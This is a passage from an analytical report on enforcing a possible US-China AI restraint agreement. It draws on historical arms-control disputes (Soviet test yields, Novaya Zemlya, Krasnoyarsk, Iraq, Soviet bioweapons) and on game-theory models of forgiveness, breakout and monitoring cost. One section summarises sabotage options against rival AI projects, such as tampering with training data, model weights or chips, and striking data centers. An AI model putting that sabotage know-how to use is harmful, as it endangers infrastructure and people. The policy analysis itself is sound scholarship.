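The graduated response does better on both counts, even if the questions never reveal anything. A compliant pair would face a punishment after about 25 years of restraint on average, instead of five. The governments would then have far fewer occasions to renegotiate, and each punishment would at least follow evidence that a skeptical official could take seriously. But two reviews are harder to sit through than one, so the governments would be more tempted to cancel the punishment when one did occur.

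On September 28, 2026, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China develop response levels together. Liu directs a center for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, he argued that AI is changing too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He wanted the two countries to track how the risks change and match their response to the level of risk.

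Liu was writing about AI risks generally, not about punishing a state that breaks an agreement. His levels would depend on what AI systems do, whereas the levels in the table depend on how likely a government is to have cheated. But some of the questions he wanted the two countries to settle would also matter to a restraint agreement, such as how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when its behavior counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Under his plan, neither country would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's AI policy, and the arrangement should keep working even if their competition got worse.

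American experts have also suggested levels of response for the planned incident channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Paul Triolo thought that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would probably prompt a notification. Neither response would include a penalty.

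Neither government appears to have adopted a scale of responses. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

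## How did past arms agreements handle doubtful evidence?

Governments have often had to respond to doubtful evidence about weapons, though not yet to a suspected violation of an AI agreement. In 1987 the Reagan administration published a list accusing the Soviet Union of twelve violations or "likely" violations of arms agreements. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such agreements, replied to each charge. O'Neill compared the two documents and sorted the charges by what the two sides disagreed about.

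| Source of the dispute | Charges |
|---|---|
| Mainly facts (6) | Mobile missile defenses; nuclear tests above the permitted size; bombers not dismantled; toxins in Cambodia; chemical weapons in Afghanistan; a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk |
| Mainly the meaning of the terms (2) | "Rapid" reloading of interceptor missiles; coding of missile-test data |
| Both (2) | The power of one long-range missile; the uses of one antiaircraft missile |
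| Neither (2) | The Krasnoyarsk radar, which both groups called a violation; joint operation of air and missile defenses, which depended on a secret understanding |

Better instruments could have helped with the six factual disputes and perhaps with parts of two more. O'Neill found a similar mix in the Soviet Union's charges against the United States.

Three of the American charges turned out differently. Later evidence undermined the charge about nuclear tests, the Soviet government conceded the one about the radar, and the anthrax outbreak proved to be a small sign of an enormous secret biological weapons program.

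### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries observed the limit from 1976, although they didn't ratify the treaty until 1990. Seismographs around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but its yield was harder to measure because American seismologists had to estimate it from seismic waves that had crossed thousands of kilometers of rock.

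Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the method. Seismologists measured the magnitude M of the first waves to arrive, then solved this equation for the yield q:

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The formula's constants, A and B, came from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. But hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet test sites, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than a Nevada test of the same size. The bias correction was meant to account for this. American scientists had good reason to want one after 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

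In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. The next year the center's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed violations.

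The Alaskan test gives a rough idea of how many more. The formula had overestimated its yield by a factor of 3.75. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, half the proper correction would still leave the yield overestimated by a factor of √3.75, or about 1.94, so the 80-kiloton test would look like a 155-kiloton one. Suppose that the Soviet sites had the same bias, and that 95% of estimates otherwise fell within a factor of two of the true yield. A legal 100-kiloton test would then appear to break the limit about 13% of the time with the full correction and about 76% of the time with half of it. Measuring more tests wouldn't have revealed the mistake, since every estimate shared the bias.

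The accusers could point out that, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests within a year of the correction and again appeared to be in violation. Moscow could have been exploiting the new formula, or its earlier tests could have been far below the limit, which would make the increase legal.

The executive branch kept accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations through the 1980s. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600, so a government planning one couldn't count on the error being in its favor. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that all the estimates for Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected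 from tests of 150 kilotons or less.

That August, each government prepared to measure a test at the other's site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The first test took place in Nevada on August 17, and the second in Kazakhstan on September 14. The Washington Post reported that the American instruments had measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismographs had measured it at 140 kilotons.

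American officials said that their test had complied, and they may well have been right, because CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30%. But they had not made the same allowance for measurement error when they judged Soviet tests.

The experiment helped the two governments agree on much better monitoring, including measurements at the test site and seismic stations inside each country. In 1990 the first Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely". Ifft, the deputy head of the American team that negotiated the treaty, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that experts came to accept that Britain's lower estimates of Soviet yields had been more accurate. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose.

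The two governments could have improved their estimates much sooner. The original treaty required them to exchange the yields of past tests, which would have shown how large the bias correction should be. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

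Van der Vink and Paine think that opponents of a complete test ban deliberately kept the dispute alive. Paine wasn't neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but they also cite someone from the other side. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so it can't monitor a ban on all tests, and working on it took time away from negotiating one.

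### One or two slight breaches a year

The negotiators knew that a government could exceed the 150-kiloton limit by accident, because weapon designers can't predict exactly how large an explosion will be. They reached an oral understanding in October 1974, and Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* set out its terms in 1976. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States would also review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

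The understanding didn't define "slight", and Scowcroft told the American negotiator not to commit to a figure. Iklé's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* had already called the understanding "too loose" and recommended tighter criteria. Iklé had learned of the understanding only about two months before he wrote the memorandum.

This allowance forgave a fixed number of breaches, as tit-for-two-tats does, so a cheater could have known in advance how many it would get away with. But a test of 155 kilotons gives a cheater little more than a test of 150 does, and the reviews were there to catch a pattern. The allowance was also less generous than it sounds. The same memorandum confirmed that American laboratories could design tests for yields of up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields are as likely to be above the design yield as below it, half of the tests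 designed for exactly 150 would exceed the limit, and a laboratory would use up its two allowed accidents after about four such tests.

The understanding covered tests that accidentally exceeded the limit, but the later dispute was about a suspected error in measuring yields. If seismologists misread a 120-kiloton test as 200 kilotons, the apparent breach wouldn't look slight, and the testing state would have no accident to explain. An AI agreement would need a separate rule for each problem. One could allow small accidental overruns of the training limit, and the other could set how far a measurement must exceed the limit before either side treats it as a breach.

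The United States and the Soviet Union had already tolerated each other's accidents under the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, but documents collected by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly.

### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On August 16, 1997, seismographs in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. The year before, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

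American analysts were already watching the site, as Smith (1997) reported in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. Satellites had photographed technicians lowering equipment into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for preparations for past tests. The tremor had also occurred close to 5 a.m. local time, and earlier Russian tests had usually taken place on the hour. On August 18 the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

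The alert wrongly placed the tremor at the test site. The committee responsible for the alert had decided that the tremor was probably at sea, but someone had mistakenly entered the coordinates of an old nuclear test. An international data center near Washington had located the tremor offshore about an hour after it happened. The tremor was beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the site, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

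The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) explained why the event must have been an earthquake. A secret nuclear test under 400 meters of water would have required a huge drilling operation, and nobody had seen one. At a station in Finland, the gap between the first waves and the slower shear waves was about eight seconds longer than for a known nuclear test, so the source had to be farther away than the test site. The shear waves were also relatively strong, as they are in earthquakes. A small aftershock followed about four hours later, and a small nuclear test there wouldn't have produced a detectable aftershock.

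The Norwegians told the Pentagon on August 21 that the tremor was offshore, and the British compared it on September 11 to a known earthquake. The CIA's committee accepted in early September that the tremor was unrelated to the activity on the island. But in October a National Security Council official still told Smith that the tremor was "more likely than not explosive in nature". In November an outside panel concluded that the event was almost certainly unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear, but it wouldn't say whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. RFE/RL reported that Russia had meanwhile demanded an apology.

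Suspicion was reasonable at first, because Norwegian seismologists knew of only one confirmed earthquake near Novaya Zemlya and the event coincided with activity at the site. The seismic network then performed well, even though its nearest station was out of service. A clerical mistake made the evidence look much stronger than it was, and officials were slow to admit it. A state estimating its false-alarm rate should therefore include mistakes made by the people who summarize the data. The planned global network was expected to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year, so if analysts misread one in 10,000, they would raise about two false alarms a year.

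The activity on the island was real too. Russia said it was running weapons experiments that didn't involve nuclear fission, which the treaty allowed. The United States had done similar experiments in Nevada that summer, after refusing a proposal to let international observers watch. If both countries had admitted observers, the cables would have been far less alarming. The treaty provides for consultations and inspections, but it wasn't in force. The Senate rejected it in 1999, after opponents argued that nobody could verify it.

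### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only along a country's borders, facing outward. This one was roughly 1,000 miles inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that the satellites had missed it for several years.

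The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have been legal. Some Americans feared it would guide interceptor missiles in a nationwide defense system. Both explanations were wrong. In a 1986 report, the CIA concluded that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviets had chosen the site because it was close to transport and cheaper to build on. The report stayed secret until 2000, according to the National Security Archive.

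There was little doubt about the breach itself. Prominent American supporters of arms control called the radar a violation in 1984, as one of them recalled in *Radar Violation*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms official, admitted the violation in an internal note of December 1986. He wrote that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations", which they disputed.

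The United States raised the matter in the commission that the two countries used for such complaints, but it stayed in the treaty and signed a new one on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. In August 1988, American officials said that further nuclear agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone. They threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to withdraw from the ABM treaty (*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Los Angeles Times). Moscow stopped construction and offered to turn the site into a space research center, but also complained about American radars in Greenland and England. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to take the radar down without conditions, and in October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty.

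Six years and three months had passed since the satellite photograph, long enough for 25 quarterly reviews. The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished and anyone could see whether construction was continuing. A forum for complaints let the accusers press their case, but Soviet officials misled them when given the chance to clarify. A truthful answer came only under a new Soviet leadership that wanted further agreements.

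### Iraq in 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This differs from a bargain in which two states both restrain themselves, but it shows how much damage a mistaken finding can do.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They relied partly on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, and on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories. US Energy Department experts thought the tubes were more likely meant for ordinary rockets. UN inspectors returned in November and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program, and the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans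 Blix, asked for several more months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no such stockpiles. It reported in 2004 that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear program and secretly destroyed most of its chemical weapons. Curveball later admitted that he had lied. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

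Iraq's own conduct made the mistake easier. It had destroyed weapons without inspectors present and without keeping full records, so in 2003 it couldn't prove that they were gone. It had also deceived inspectors for years. Before 1991 it had run a secret nuclear program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how the IAEA's failure to detect the program drove governments to strengthen inspections. That missed detection in the 1980s also made everyone more suspicious, which helped cause the false alarm twenty years later.

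Even a very suspicious government could have learned from the inspections. Suppose it began 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and thought the inspectors would by then have had a 70% chance of finding them. Finding nothing should have reduced its confidence to 73%. If a few more months of inspections had raised the total chance of finding them to 90%, still finding nothing would have reduced its confidence to 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why the extra months were worth having.

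It is hard to say how far this was an honest false alarm. The 2005 commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. But the Bush administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and its leaders described the evidence as more certain than it was. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

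The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100, giving the convention 19 and the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons 59. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, but few people would dispute that START had stronger verification provisions.

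The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons program at about the same time. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The United States suspected an accident at the facility and asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

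American experts were divided. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a longtime opponent of biological weapons, found the meat story plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The team published its results in 1994, two years after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility.

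Outsiders learned the program's real scale from a defector rather than from technical monitoring. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, fled to Britain and described it. The American and British governments protested, mostly in private, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. Russia later agreed to more visits, but they stopped in the mid-1990s, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories. The convention allows states to take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

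The US government was right about Sverdlovsk but badly underestimated the rest of the Soviet biological weapons program. Of the five cases, this one is most like secret AI research, because the same laboratories and skills serve legal and illegal purposes and outsiders may see little.

### What made the difference?

| Case | Was the accusation right? | Did the instruments improve? | Forum for complaints | Main response | Domestic demand for the accusation |
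|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | Never proven | Yes, but about twelve years late | Consultations | Public charges, delayed ratification | Strong among opponents of a full test ban |
| Novaya Zemlya | No | Already adequate | None in force for the new treaty | Diplomatic protest | Some, from the same opponents |
| Krasnoyarsk | Yes | Satellites were enough once they found it | Joint commission | Threats to withhold new agreements | Strong, but supporters of arms control agreed |
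| Iraq | No | Yes, until the war stopped the inspections | Security Council, with inspectors | War | Strong in the administration |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, but far too narrow | Little; a defector revealed the scale | Weak | Private protest, limited visits | Mixed |

The damage from a mistake seems to have depended mostly on whether the response could be reversed. The United States was wrong about the 1997 tremor, but it could withdraw its complaint with only some embarrassment. By the time its error about Iraq was clear, it had already gone to war. A forum for complaints didn't reliably prevent mistakes, since Iraq, the case with the best-equipped forum, ended worst.

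Domestic politics is a poor guide to whether an accusation is true. Opponents of arms control were eager to accuse Moscow over both the nuclear tests and the Krasnoyarsk radar, but had a much stronger case on the radar. A more useful check is whether people with the opposite motive agree. Supporters of arms control accepted the charge about the radar but not the one about the nuclear tests. In 1997 the governments of Norway and Britain, both American allies, doubted the CIA's account. This check can fail too, since Meselson was wrong about Sverdlovsk for years.

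None of these disputes led to the endless retaliation that the theory predicts for tit-for-tat. The closest case was in 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, after citing Soviet violations. The Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and the two countries signed the intermediate-range missile treaty a year later. Governments can evidently stop retaliating when strict tit-for-tat would continue. The United States and the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons each, so one more bomber or one larger test hardly threatened them.

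These five cases can't provide an error rate. All five are famous because something went wrong, and historians rarely write about quiet compliance or doubts that were quickly settled. Violations that nobody discovered are missing altogether. The cases also differ in many ways, so they can't prove that a particular forum or instrument caused a better outcome. Four of them involve Moscow and Washington, and the United States was an accuser in all five.

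### From warheads to chips

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear agreements more systematically. He looked at three kinds of agreement, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, US and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each. Weaker, earlier systems had missed secret facilities, as in Iraq before 1991.

This is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each strong system. If a system has caught three cheaters out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It could be even lower, because nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed. Baker also leaves out biological weapons, where the record is much worse.

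He argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepare for it. They would need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing private data, at an acceptable price. They should also start with a limited system that they can expand quickly when leaders want to, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. But a weak early system will make more mistakes, and people can remember a mistake for a long time, as the Iraq case shows.

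Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed triggers for checks to transfer to AI fairly easily, but they think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain or justify. They found that some of the strongest provisions were in treaties between Washington and Moscow, where each side had the incentive and the power to demand them. That is mildly good news for an agreement between the United States and China.

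AI also lacks some physical features that helped nuclear inspectors. Plutonium and enriched uranium are rare and radioactive, and a nuclear test shakes the ground, but AI chips are in ordinary use all over the world. A developer also can't unlearn a prohibited method the way the Soviet Union could demolish its radar. AI changes faster too. At the growth rate in Gan's model, computing power would increase nearly 6,000-fold during a dispute as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk.

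AI monitoring may be easier to test than nuclear monitoring because the tests would not require explosions. The seismologists argued for more than a decade about a correction that they could have settled with a few explosions of known size. Before either accused the other, two governments could test their AI monitoring with training runs of agreed size. Each would carry out several of these runs, mixed with ordinary work, while the other government monitored it. Inspectors could then measure how often the monitoring flagged honest work and how often it missed known violations.

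## Does forgiveness still make sense when one missed violation could be decisive?

A state can risk forgiving a violation in a repeated game because there will be another review. In the worked example, a state that overlooks one violation loses 3 in an agreement worth 40, and it can still retaliate three months later if the other side cheats again. A breakout, a secret advance large enough to give the cheater a decisive lead, could remove the chance to retaliate.

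Suppose that B can attempt a breakout worth W. If A responds in time, both states race and get 0 from then on. If A misses the violation or forgives it, B gets W. Complying is worth 40 to B, so (leaving out discounting) the attempt doesn't pay as long as

[β + (1 − β)g] × W ≤ 40.

With β = 0.20 and no forgiveness, A deters any breakout worth less than 200, or five times the value of the agreement. The limit falls to 86 if A forgives a third of apparent violations, and to 67 if it forgives half. Against ordinary cheating, A could forgive half and still barely deter it. Tit-for-two-tats does even worse because A always overlooks a first violation, so B would gain from any breakout worth more than 40 that it could finish within one review.

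But some retaliation can't be undone either. If A bombs a data center and then learns that B had complied, it can't put things right at the next review. A possible breakout raises M, the harm from ignoring a real violation, but a response that could start a war raises F, the harm from a false accusation. If both rise in the same proportion, the probability of guilt that justifies an accusation, F/(F + M), doesn't change, so high stakes alone don't justify acting on weak evidence.

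### Which responses can a state undo?

| Response | If the other side had complied | If the breakout was real |
|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | A can lift them, though lost sales and trust may not return | Probably too slow to stop a run on chips already installed |
| Resumed development | A can pause again, but its developers keep what they learned | Works if A restarts before B's lead becomes decisive |
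| Sabotage | B can often restart from a saved copy, but may discover the attack and retaliate | Can delay the project if A knows which one to attack |
| Military strike | A can't undo deaths or destruction, and B may strike back | Can destroy a known site, but not a hidden one |

Resuming development, the standard punishment in the earlier calculations, looks fairly mild but gets more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study chips with a built-in processor that could verify or restrict their use. They warn that under an agreement that only verifies behavior, states would still own large amounts of computing power that they could immediately redirect to forbidden work. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a race that restarted after an 18-month pause would begin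 with eight times as much of it as the original race had when the agreement stopped it. A fixed punishment of three months of development would then allow far more progress than the negotiators might have expected.

### The case for strict enforcement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up every later military innovation and gain a lasting monopoly on power. If that state lost control of its AI, every other state would be in danger too. In either case, a victim that forgave the wrong violation might never be able to apply what it learned from the mistake.

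*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses doubt that promises can prevent a state from bidding for AI dominance. Militaries want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," the paper states. It proposes deterrence by sabotage instead, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

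The rivals would start with espionage and could then escalate:

- **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers tamper with training data, a model's weights or the chips, so that the finished model performs badly.
- **Overt cyberattacks:** hackers visibly disrupt a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- **Physical attacks:** a state strikes data centers or their power supply.
- **Wider hostilities:** a state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

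Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that a state couldn't easily protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

The possibility of sabotage is a better argument for strictness than the high stakes alone, because it could make false accusations less harmful. If a mistaken cyberattack did 20 units of harm to A and a missed breakout did 400, A should attack whenever it thought the chance of guilt was above about 5%, even if it believed B was probably complying.

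### Can a state see what it should sabotage?

Those figures assume that B tolerates mistaken attacks and that A can tell which projects to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a sabotage standoff is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to disrupt them. Satellites can find a data center but can't show what its chips are computing, so a state could be able to attack one without knowing whether there was a violation to stop.

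More observers can make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival considers the risk unacceptable. The most suspicious rival would then set the alarm threshold for everyone. If three rivals watched the same compliant state, each with an α of 0.05 and errors independent of the others', the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14% per review and 46% per year.

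Covert sabotage also creates a new kind of false alarm. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so an attacker can pass off sabotage as an ordinary fault, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage. But if B knows this, it may blame A for a run that failed because of a bug. If B doesn't suspect anything, the sabotage delays B's project without deterring B from trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. These two positions seem to conflict, because an attack that looks like an ordinary fault is easy to misread.

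They do propose ways to reduce these risks. States could agree on what each level of escalation means, build large data centers far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might eventually report whether a site had complied without revealing anything else about it. Another idea they mention is joint off-switches. With all these measures, the standoff would look a lot like a verified restraint agreement, with sabotage as the penalty.

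Retaliation may not stop at sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but object that it threatens military escalation. If AI improved security and surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible, only missile threats would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable. A state that received a doubtful signal would then have to either ignore it or take an action it could never undo.

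### The case for tolerance

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same fear as advocates of strict enforcement but reach a different conclusion. Suppose superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation. A rival that saw a project to build it would have reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. A false alarm that convinced a government it was in this position might do as much harm as a real project. The invasion of Iraq shows that a mistaken finding about weapons can contribute to a war.

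They describe the situation as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it believes the other will. Each state therefore needs to be reassured rather than deterred from greed. Harsh responses to weak evidence would be counterproductive because they would give a peaceful rival a reason to be afraid.

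Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide the reassurance, partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks optimistic for early monitoring, which would rely on ambiguous signs such as chip orders. They also borrow the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive from people who want the United States to race, without trying to prove it, and show how dangerous a race would be if it were true. A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains or intervene in time. If progress is gradual, one missed violation matters less and forgiveness makes sense again.

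Advocates of tolerance also fear the race that would restart if the agreement collapsed. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth more than 1, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning the race is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement collapses once anyone detects a violation, but acknowledge that real suspicions would range from a refused inspection to a secret training run.

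A small addition to their model shows how sure a state should be before it restarts. Suppose that restarting always leads to a race with even odds, and that waiting gives A 1 if B is innocent and 0 if B is guilty. If the race has a probability D of ending in catastrophe, A should restart when

P(guilt) > 1 − 0.75(1 − D).

| Risk that the race ends in catastrophe, D | Restart if guilt is more likely than |
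|---|---|
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 85% |

In the worked example, an average alarm meant a 46% chance of guilt. After such an alarm, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should restart development, and one that put it at 50% should wait. The two governments could agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do, because much of the argument between strictness and tolerance is about how dangerous a race would be.

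### A response window that shrinks

Gan's model estimates how long a state can safely take to respond. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind have both paused development. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. This takes longer than six months because most of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

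The time available to respond, or response window, shrinks as computing power grows during the pause.

Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and gets no timely response | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| A country keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

These figures combine the value of survival, a share of strategic control, development costs and the risk of catastrophe, which is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Survival is worth 1, full control is worth 4, and pausing costs 0.2. For example, a country that pauses along with its rival keeps half the control, so it gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

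If inspectors catch a breakout within the window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability q of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

or q ≥ 0.7/2.2, which is about 32%. A fairly low chance of detection is enough because a country that gets caught loses 1.5, while one that succeeds gains only 0.7.

But an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. That would matter a lot if a government misjudged the odds or couldn't control its own military, though it might not if every government calculated as the model assumes. To cut the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring. Each gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither would spend that much. Enforcement strict enough to stop a reckless rival would therefore require much cheaper monitoring than Gan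 assumes.

Even 32% gets more expensive as the window shrinks, because inspectors have less time to find the secret project:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost needed for deterrence (limit: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches the limit at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep cooperating until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, they could never start. With a two-month delay between a finding and the restart, cooperation could last only until month 10.9. If the agreement also committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would be safer and could last until month 25.5.

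Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would need much longer. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as 18.9 months, though the comparison is loose because the pause in the model begins earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. A rival closer to the leader would also leave less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and the same six-month lag, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement couldn't begin at the assumed monitoring cost.

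The model may overstate the danger of a missed violation because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But the leader still reaches the more advanced milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and it has nobody to copy once it is ahead. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

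Gan also models a much more dangerous race, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after discovering a breakout, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Advocates of tolerance may be right that restarting would be reckless, but if they made the leader's decisions, a follower who knew this could cheat.

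### Adding false findings

Gan's model assumes that every finding of a violation is true. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out false findings and says they could make agreement harder. The extension below is this report's own.

Suppose that a false finding ends a compliant pause with probability f, after which both countries race. Complying is then worth 2.5 with probability 1 − f and 1.0 with probability f, or

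1 + 1.5(1 − f).

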